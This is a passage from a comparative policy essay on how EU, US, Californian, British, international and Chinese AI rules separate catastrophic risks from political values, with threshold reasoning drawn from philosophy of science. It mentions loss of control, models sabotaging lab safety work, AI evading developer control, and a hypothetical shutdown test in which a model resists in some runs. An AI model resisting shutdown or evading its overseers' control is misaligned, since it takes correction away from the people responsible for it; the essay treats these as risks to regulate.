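The process is also fairly closed. The Commission told the campaign group that it held no documents showing which organisations the committee's experts work for, and that it doesn't receive agendas or minutes directly. The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, treats this as unresolved and asks whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness. China's service standard is more open on this narrow point, because its preface names the organisations and people who drafted it.

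Among later critics, Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, are more concerned about companies than standards bodies. They argue that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight, so it may protect rights, democracy and the rule of law much less than it promises. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), propose that standards bodies leave hard moral questions to the people affected, to decide locally. Standards would require companies to test their systems and publish the results.

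The proposal suits a hiring system, because an employer and its staff can look at the error rates and decide which they will accept. It is a poor fit for weapons knowledge, because the people a pathogen might kill never buy the model or read its documentation and so can't make that decision locally.

### Two lists in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers severe risk, and it separates weapons from wider social harms more clearly than the Act does. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter, which gives companies one way to show that they meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security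 Chapter*.

Every signatory has to assess four "specified" risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The company also compiles a second list of its own by considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on many examples, including freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, concentration of power, and illegal, hateful or false content.

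A risk on the second list stays there only if the company finds it systemic, which means that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Many social harms could fail the first condition. For example, a company could drop discrimination by arguing that older and weaker models also produce discriminatory answers, but it can't drop weapons or loss of control this way.

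For each risk that remains, the company describes how the harm might happen, tests the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. It evaluates every risk separately, so a good result on hateful content can't make up for a bad one on pathogens, whereas it could under the qualified rate in China's service standard.

The drafters argued over the second list with some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* found that the second draft required companies to consider risks to fundamental rights but, unlike with cyberattacks and manipulation, did not always require them to assess those risks. The next draft made even considering them voluntary, and the lawmakers protested that they had never intended this.

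The lawmakers and the drafters disagreed about how to apply the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The lawmakers held that capability decides which models the duties cover, and that the maker of a covered model must then deal with all its serious harms. The drafters applied the phrase to the risk itself. Their reading is closer to the Act's definition, which calls systemic risk "a risk that is specific to" those capabilities. Recital 110 supports the lawmakers' reading, since it mentions democratic processes and discriminatory content as examples of systemic risk. As a compromise, the final Code requires companies to draw on the list of social harms but lets them remove a harm that fails the conditions.

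### Where harmful manipulation falls

Of the four specified risks, only harmful manipulation is largely political. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and states that it could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. The Code requires the same assessment for this risk as for risks from chemical weapons such as nerve agents.

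The definition is mostly about method and scale. As written, it would cover a deceptive mass campaign in favour of the EU just as much as one against it. The word "persuasion" is harder to apply, because ordinary election campaigns also try to persuade large populations, often with personalised messages. A company will probably be the first to decide when persuasion becomes distortion.

Under the Code, each company sets its own risk tiers, the levels at which it must add safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how much these tiers could vary between companies.

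| Specified risk | Example of a tier in METR's draft |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model solves, half the time, attack challenges that would take a median expert eight hours |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model makes it significantly more likely that non-experts succeed with a weapon able to kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control | The model completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
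| Harmful manipulation | None, only a note that developers should define a measurable tier |

METR stresses that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers. METR's draft also has a second tier for models that could sabotage a laboratory's safety work. Although METR is an experienced testing organisation and suggested numbers for cyberattacks and weapons, it left the manipulation row empty for others to work out. Manipulation legally belongs with the severe risks, but in practice it is about as hard to measure as the social harms on the second list.

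The Code comes close to requiring companies to set a threshold for catastrophic risk. Each company has to describe levels of risk, state which safeguards each level needs, and judge whether the risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. But each company chooses its own levels, so two companies could set very different thresholds. The main outside check is the Commission's AI Office, which receives an unredacted copy of each company's framework and can compare them.

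In July 2025 xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. This let it adopt the severe-risk rules without accepting the EU's view of authors' rights, but it also had to accept the list of social harms, because that list is in the safety chapter too.

### NIST's framework and the order to revise it

The main American text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary. According to NIST, more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy, and fairness with "harmful biases managed". Its section on fairness states that people in different cultures see fairness differently. Under Govern 3, a heading in its core, the framework asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity,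 inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks.

The framework pays little attention to severe risk, though one passage advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if catastrophic risks are present. This advice is stronger than anything in the severe-risk clauses of TC260's frameworks, but it is voluntary and includes no test for whether such risks are present.

NIST's companion profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, mixes severe risks and social values much more. It lists twelve risks in alphabetical order. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is on the same list as harmful bias, environmental impacts, obscene content and "information integrity", which covers misinformation. The profile doesn't combine these into one score, and readers can use the weapons entry without the others.

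The Trump administration objected to some of these values. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The plan's list didn't include fairness or harmful bias, so a revised framework could keep both. A cautious editor might cut more than the listed topics, such as the introduction's references to sustainability and to harm to "the environment, and the planet".

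More than a year later, very little in the text had changed. In August 2026, NIST's website carried a notice that a revision was in progress, above an old summary that still included fairness. A copy of the core from July still had the heading on diversity. In the 2023 edition, NIST had committed to a formal review by 2028 at the latest, so some revision was due anyway, though not necessarily this one. NIST has also begun work on a profile for critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

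NIST's framework still contains advice about diversity that the American government has ordered NIST to delete. The framework is voluntary, so American companies can follow that advice or ignore it, though those that sell to the government have less freedom.

### The order on "woke AI"

The administration issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the same day as the Action Plan. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

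Most people would probably accept these principles as summarised. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and describes it as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It doesn't name any dogma that the administration's own supporters hold. Under the order, a developer whose model explains systemic racism as an established fact runs a more obvious risk of getting into trouble than one whose model denies it.

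The order and NIST's framework could place conflicting demands on a developer. NIST advises developers to manage harmful bias, for example by adjusting a model to show women as engineers more often. The first problem listed in the order is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures. A developer can correct a stereotype about engineers without altering historical figures, but an agency would have to decide which adjustments count as neutral.

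Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. Vought (2025), as head of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply them in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies have to follow the office's instructions. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that a company could lose federal business if its model appeared to break the guidelines. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, describes the seven-page memo as mainly a set of transparency requirements, which may make it milder in practice than the order's title suggests. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) passed the rules on to its own buyers and said that agencies "must enforce" both principles.

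The order does not apply to what a company sells to customers outside the government. A developer could keep a separate model for the government, but adjusting one model for all its customers would often be cheaper. If many developers use a single model, a purchasing rule will affect the answers that ordinary users get. This is only a plausible guess so far, and confirming it would require testing the same models before and after the rule.

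The order doesn't cover weapons or loss of control, but the Action Plan covers both politics and severe risks. One section is on free speech and "American values", and others direct CAISI to test advanced models for risks from cyberattacks and biological and other weapons. The plan also calls for the government to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which explains why CAISI's comparison two months later reported results on both political answers and agent hijacking.

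### California's numerical definition

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has the most exact definition of catastrophe in any of these texts. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

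- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

These thresholds also reflect value judgments. An incident that destroys $1.1 billion of property but injures nobody counts as catastrophic, while one that kills 40 people and destroys little property does not. The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly, so if a model discriminated against a million job applicants or gradually misled voters, the damage would not be catastrophic under SB 53, however serious. The lawmakers chose a narrow set of sudden physical and financial harms that people with very different politics can agree on.

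The act also contains broader values, in a separate part that sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Deleting that part would not change the definition of catastrophe, so the severe-risk rules can be separated from those values almost completely.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The law's figures for how much harm counts as catastrophic don't set a catastrophic-risk line by themselves, because they don't specify a test result that would show a model could cause that harm. SB 53 also lets each developer set its own capability thresholds and doesn't require it to stop when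 a model reaches one.

Texts with few political values can still define severe risks differently. Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control and found that the European Code doesn't treat it as necessarily permanent, whereas the International AI Safety Report, a large scientific review, requires that people have no clear path to regaining it. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and covers a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. An agent that deleted the wrong files could meet the bill's definition but would fall far short of the report's.

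### Britain's change of name

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's early plans for the institute had included testing for biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy, as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Under the announced changes, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

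Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, which was partly right. The institute kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks and studying how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The clearest change was that bias was no longer an official priority.

The institute's purpose still included values after its name changed. Kyle said he wanted to protect people from those who would use AI against Britain's institutions, democratic values and way of life. That is a political aim, and a Chinese translator could comfortably use *anquan* for it. But it sets no rules for what a chatbot says about Parliament. The European Code's drafters note, in the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that the British institute has no regulation to enforce. Its remit determines what its scientists study, but places no requirements on companies concerning values or severe risk.

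Labour had come to power in July 2024, seven months before the announcement, but it is unclear how much the change of government explains the change of name. The announcement came days after a summit in Paris where Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and where the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised what he saw as excessive concern with AI safety. The British government may have wanted to stay close to Washington, or it may have thought that one institute couldn't study everything.

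### What the international standards leave open

International standards bodies have to satisfy countries with very different politics, including China, so their texts tend to name values without defining what those values require. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, an organisation adopts a policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses both risks and the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies. An annex suggests objectives such as fairness, privacy, safety and environmental impact. Outside auditors can certify that the organisation has a working management system, but the organisation decides which objectives matter and how much risk it will accept.

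Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate and forbid quite different content. China has adopted the text as a national standard, GB/T 45081, and a Chinese company could use it unchanged to manage compliance with the core socialist values.

The definition of risk affects whose interests count. ISO standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a management standard are normally the organisation's own. The EU's request to CEN and CENELEC defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, a company using the first definition would look at consequences for itself, such as lawsuits, while one using the second would start with the harm to the applicants. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, therefore advises that standards for the AI Act must prioritise risks to the health, safety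 and rights of individuals. ISO/IEC 42001 includes an assessment of effects on people, which partly closes this gap.

ISO/IEC TR 24368, published in 2022, surveys ethical theories and themes such as fairness, human control, respect for the rule of law and labour practices. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so a country can accept it without committing to anything. NIST took its definitions of sustainability and professional responsibility from the report. If NIST removes the passage on sustainability, it will be removing wording that an international committee agreed on.

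Neither ISO text sets a limit on weapons knowledge or loss of control. A regulator that wanted one would have to add it.

### What new governments could remove

American policy on AI values changed fastest because so much of it depended on the president. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government and also had sections on equity and civil rights. Donald Trump revoked the whole order, including the reporting requirement, on his first day in office in January 2025. The Department of Energy notes that new White House memos on AI replaced the previous administration's in April 2025.

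Trump might have revoked the severe-risk rules even if the order had contained no equity sections, since his advisers also disliked the reporting duty as a burden on companies. But combining the two made the order easy to revoke, because his supporters could attack all of it as ideological.

The new administration kept an interest in severe risks. In June 2025 it turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as did its British counterpart after its own change of name. Officials in both countries were more willing to drop work on bias and misinformation than work on weapons.

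The European list of values has been steadier. A new Commission took office in December 2024, and its standards request of June 2025 still required protection for democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The Commission had little choice, because those words are in the AI Act, which only the Parliament and the member states together can amend. Similarly, a new governor of California couldn't cancel SB 53 by decree, although Congress could override it with a federal law.

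## How far the parallel between Chinese and Western standards holds

An old argument in the philosophy of science suggests that the Chinese and Western texts may be more alike than they look. Nobody can prove a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The statistical methods may be identical in both cases, but the standards of proof differ because of a moral judgement that deaths are worse than broken belts.

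### The value judgement inside a threshold

The same reasoning applies to a rule for halting an AI system. Suppose a regulator thinks a system will cause a disaster with probability p. Halting a safe system has a cost F, for a false alarm, such as lost income or delayed medicines. Letting a dangerous one run has a cost M, for a missed disaster. On average, letting the system run costs p × M and halting it costs (1 − p) × F, so it pays to halt when

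p > F / (F + M)

If a missed disaster is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1 percent probability of disaster. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. If one regulator used the first ratio and another used the second, they would make opposite decisions when both estimated the probability at 5 percent, even though they had the same evidence and were both honest.

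One objection is that experts should report only the probability and leave politicians to weigh the consequences. Rudner replies that an expert who reports 5 percent has already accepted the hypothesis that the figure is 5 percent, and had to decide when the evidence for it was good enough.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes this reply more practical. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and she finds it at every stage of research, including the choice of method and the classification of data. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in animals, a stricter test of statistical significance raises fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, and reducing both errors requires a better experiment.

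The same thing can happen in a shutdown test. Suppose a model clearly resists in 4 of 100 runs and does something ambiguous in another 8. One evaluator reports 4 percent, and might not tell the regulator about the ambiguous runs, while another reports 12 percent. A regulator who crudely treated that figure as the probability of disaster and set a limit of 10 percent would let the system run on the first report and halt it on the second.

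Philosophers still dispute whether the argument holds for pure science, where a person can believe something without acting on it. That dispute matters less for standards, because a committee writing a standard decides what companies should do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that defining risk thresholds involves "thorny normative trade-offs". It recommends using them to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for decisions, partly because AI risks are extremely hard to estimate.

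### Why this doesn't make the texts equivalent

Rudner's argument applies to belt buckles as well as nerve agents. If every quality inspection involves a value judgement, then TC260's frameworks, the European Code and California's SB 53 do too, but this does not show whether their values are similar or equally defensible.

Douglas's distinction between two roles for values is more useful here. In an indirect role, values determine how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of error. In a direct role, they settle a choice regardless of the evidence, as when ethics forbids an experiment on people without their consent. Values play an indirect role in setting the threshold for halting a system, but a direct role in a ban on harming the national image, because an accurate answer could still break the ban.

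Western texts also base rules directly on values. The EU's ban on social scoring would apply even if the scores predicted behaviour perfectly. The distinction is therefore between severe-risk thresholds and rules about content and conduct, rather than between China and the West.

Rudner also thought that objectivity requires people to be precise about their value judgements. The Chinese service standard does fairly well here because its pass rates are public, although a precisely stated judgement can still be a bad one. The American order on "woke AI" includes no such figures.

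### Six tests

The table below compares the texts that come closest to governing political answers in each system. The last row also covers the texts on severe risk.

| Test | China: Interim Measures and service standard | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | US: Executive Order 14319 and the budget office's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the values protect | The state and its political system, and also individuals and companies | Mainly individuals, and also democratic institutions | Government users and the public, from what the order calls ideological bias |
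| How specific the duty is | 31 risks, with minimum numbers of questions and pass rates | Specific bans, with broader duties that depend on late standards or company judgement | Two broad principles and a list of documents to disclose |
| Sanction | A blocked launch, an order to correct, or suspension | Fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices | Loss of the contract, with the supplier paying to remove the model |
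| Courts and public comment | The public can comment on draft standards, but courts can't strike down the Measures | Courts can annul EU law, and lawmakers can amend it, but standards committees are fairly closed | Courts can hear constitutional claims, and any president can revoke the order |
| Whether critics may publish | Technical criticism is possible, but open opposition to the political purpose is risky | Yes | Yes, though officials have put pressure on companies |
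| Separability from severe-risk clauses | The standard has none, and those in the frameworks are mostly separable | The Code lists severe risks separately, but one of them is largely political | The order has none, and SB 53 is almost completely separable |

The rows on courts and critics matter most for thresholds, because they affect whether anyone can correct a bad value judgement. If a regulator sets a threshold at 10 percent and most people would prefer 1 percent, somebody has to be able to find this out, say so and force a change. Chinese engineers can object to a badly drafted clause during a TC260 consultation, but they can't safely campaign to delete the item on subversion.

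The American texts are easy to change, which is partly a weakness. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a citizen who got a biased answer from an agency's chatbot couldn't sue under it. A company could still argue that the government had used the order to violate its constitutional rights.

### A critical question in three systems

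Suppose a user asks a public chatbot what the ruling party or government has done badly, and whether it should lose power.

The Chinese standard contains no rule against criticism as such. The assessment methods in CSET's translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* call for each provider to set its own procedures and criteria for recognising the 31 risks. The provider therefore makes the first decision about whether a list of the party's mistakes harms the national image, and whether arguing for the party's removal is incitement to subvert the state.

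Refusing is also risky, because a model that avoids questions about China's political system can fail the must-answer test. The safest response is probably an answer in official terms that admits only the mistakes the party has admitted, such as the Cultural Revolution. The company is still formally free to let its model criticise a pension rule or a city's flood defences, though a cautious company might not allow it.

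The EU AI Act leaves it almost entirely to the provider whether a model attacks the government, defends it or declines to answer. National laws still apply. German criminal law, for example, has heavier penalties for insulting politicians than for insulting other people, and prosecutors could charge a user who published an abusive answer about a minister. The Act becomes relevant when someone uses such answers for a political purpose. A campaign that sent a million voters personalised versions of the same criticism could raise questions under the Act's rules on election software or the Code's rules on mass manipulation that a single answer wouldn't.

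In the United States, no federal text prescribes how a chatbot sold to the public should answer. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) covers only the models that agencies buy, and even those models could write the criticism on request. They would have to answer factual questions truthfully, even when the truth embarrassed the president.

American officials have sometimes objected to chatbots' answers. On 9 July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, Bailey (2025), then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Microsoft about how chatbots responded when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last. Bailey suggested that the answers might violate a state law against deceptive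 business practices. He demanded internal records from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta on how they select and censor what goes into their models.

Two legal scholars interviewed for Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* thought the companies had a strong defence. In *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 decision, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech for them. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said officials couldn't lawfully use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how a chatbot ranks Trump. But Evelyn Douek of Stanford warned that this rule doesn't help if companies would rather appease officials than resist. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or didn't reply.

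The federal government has also changed the answers of its own chatbot. According to The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*, the America.gov chatbot first answered that official findings had not shown widespread fraud that changed the 2020 election result. A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it did not provide political commentary. The magazine is hostile to Trump, but CNN's Daniel Dale had posted about the same change. The change removed an accurate answer to a factual question, which is hard to reconcile with an order that promises truth-seeking. However, a government can reasonably limit a service chatbot to questions about benefits and forms, and the change didn't affect private models.

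The three systems therefore differ most in what a company can do when officials dislike an answer. An American company can publish the complaint, keep the answer and go to court, but it risks losing government business. A Chinese company that did the same would be challenging the regulator that decides whether its product stays available.

### Whether Western texts impose an ideology too

Chinese commentators often accuse the West of hypocrisy about AI safety. In Global Times, an unnamed expert at a Beijing security company accused Western governments of "politicized double standards". The expert was talking about tracking code that Anthropic put in its programming tool to detect copying, so the remark is weak evidence about safety standards.

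A better example is the EU's rule against building on international standards that conflict with Union values. The White House also believes American developers have built an ideology into their models, although it means a very different ideology from the one Chinese critics would name.

Some evidence suggests that Western models have a political slant. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises a Washington Post analysis of answers on about 29 sensitive topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent of the time, but never gave only the right-leaning view. However, none of the Western safety texts requires this slant. It could come from the training data or from the companies' own choices, and a competitor can sell a model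 that leans the other way.

The best reply to the charge of ideology is that a value can restrict conduct without restricting opinion. A company can follow every rule in the AI Act and still sell a model that argues for repealing the Act, leaving the EU or abolishing human rights law. No company in China can lawfully offer the public a model that argues for ending party rule. This reply is strong for the EU but weaker for American procurement, where the government objects to the opinions in models' answers.

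### Protecting rights and protecting rulers

Many people would say that protecting rights differs in kind from banning subversion. Rights protect people from the government as well as from companies, and the right to free expression lets them attack the rules themselves. A ban on subversion instead protects the officials who enforce it and suppresses the criticism that could show the ban to be a mistake.

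The best reply is that this difference applies to individual clauses, and both the Chinese and Western texts contain clauses of each kind. Sixteen of the 31 Chinese risks concern discrimination or the rights of other people, and a patient in Shanghai needs protection from a chatbot that leaks medical records as much as a patient in Lyon does. Western texts also protect institutions. The AI Act, for example, protects democracy.

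Not all of the Chinese standard is therefore regime protection, and not every Western clause defends individual rights. But the distinction still holds for the clauses on subversion and the national image. Protecting democracy includes protecting people's ability to vote the government out, while protecting the socialist system, as Chinese law defines it, rules that out. These aims differ in kind even if officials on both sides sincerely believe their system benefits everyone.

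### How far the American orders narrow the gap

The order on "woke AI" partly resembles the Chinese approach, because it uses the state's power to influence how AI answers political questions. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI", which describes a political dispute in the language of catastrophe. As with *anquan*, a reader who saw only the word "threat" wouldn't know which kind of danger the author meant.

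Enforcement has also become more detailed. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance for its buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’*). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the principles. The guidance treats compliance as a material part of the contract, so the department can act against a supplier that fails to correct a violation. 商傳媒 reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted terms that would require suppliers to prove compliance and accept government tests.

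The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic is perhaps a closer parallel to China's mixing of politics and safety, because a disagreement about limits on the use of powerful AI became a dispute about political loyalty and national security. According to 商傳媒, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its systems. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon classed it as a supply-chain risk.

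The main argument against equivalence is that the order requires so little. A supplier can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), its specifications or its test results. Vought's memo requires at least a use policy, a model or data summary, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo doesn't ban any particular model. Lawfare criticises it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and largely exempting existing contracts.

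For some uses, Vought suggests that agencies also request the results of political bias tests and details of any change made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. A supplier might therefore have to disclose, under the same request, both a Chinese content filter that suppresses criticism of a government and a European bias correction that may prevent discrimination in hiring.

American companies have also been able to resist openly. A trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, among others, wrote to the General Services Administration that its draft terms were vague and hard to implement, since language models give probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate. It proposed requiring only "commercially reasonable efforts" from suppliers. Anthropic sued over its blacklisting, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security.

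The gap has narrowed more in what American officials want from companies than in what they can force them to do. A scored federal test of political answers would narrow it much further, particularly if a company had to pass before it could sell to any agency. Such a test would resemble the Chinese qualified rate, though a company that failed could still sell to private customers.

### Agreeing on severe risk alone

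Governments may be able to agree on severe risks without first agreeing about elections or censorship. If one government would halt a system at a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and another at 10 percent, both would halt a system at 15 percent and let one run at 0.5 percent. They would disagree only about systems between 1 and 10 percent. They could therefore sign an agreement to halt any system above 10 percent, and the more cautious government could keep its stricter limit at home.

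The best reply is that rivalry makes a false alarm more harmful. Suppose each government fears that its rival will pull ahead if it halts a system alone. For the cautious government, the loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 11, against 99 for a missed disaster, so the probability of disaster at which it would halt a system rises from 1 to 10 percent. For the other government, the loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 6, against 9 for a missed disaster, and its threshold rises from 10 to 40 percent. At a 15 percent chance of disaster, the second government would now let its own system run, although it considers the disaster just as bad as before.

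An agreement could remove much of that extra disadvantage of halting, because neither side would fall behind if both halted. The two lines would then return to about 1 and 10 percent. This works only if each government can check that the other has stopped. The lack of verification therefore affects where each government sets its own line, as well as whether it trusts the other to respect a shared one.

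The governments would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. If one of them counted a mass protest organised through a chatbot, its estimates would include events that the other regards as ordinary politics, and an agreed 10 percent threshold would apply to different systems in each country.
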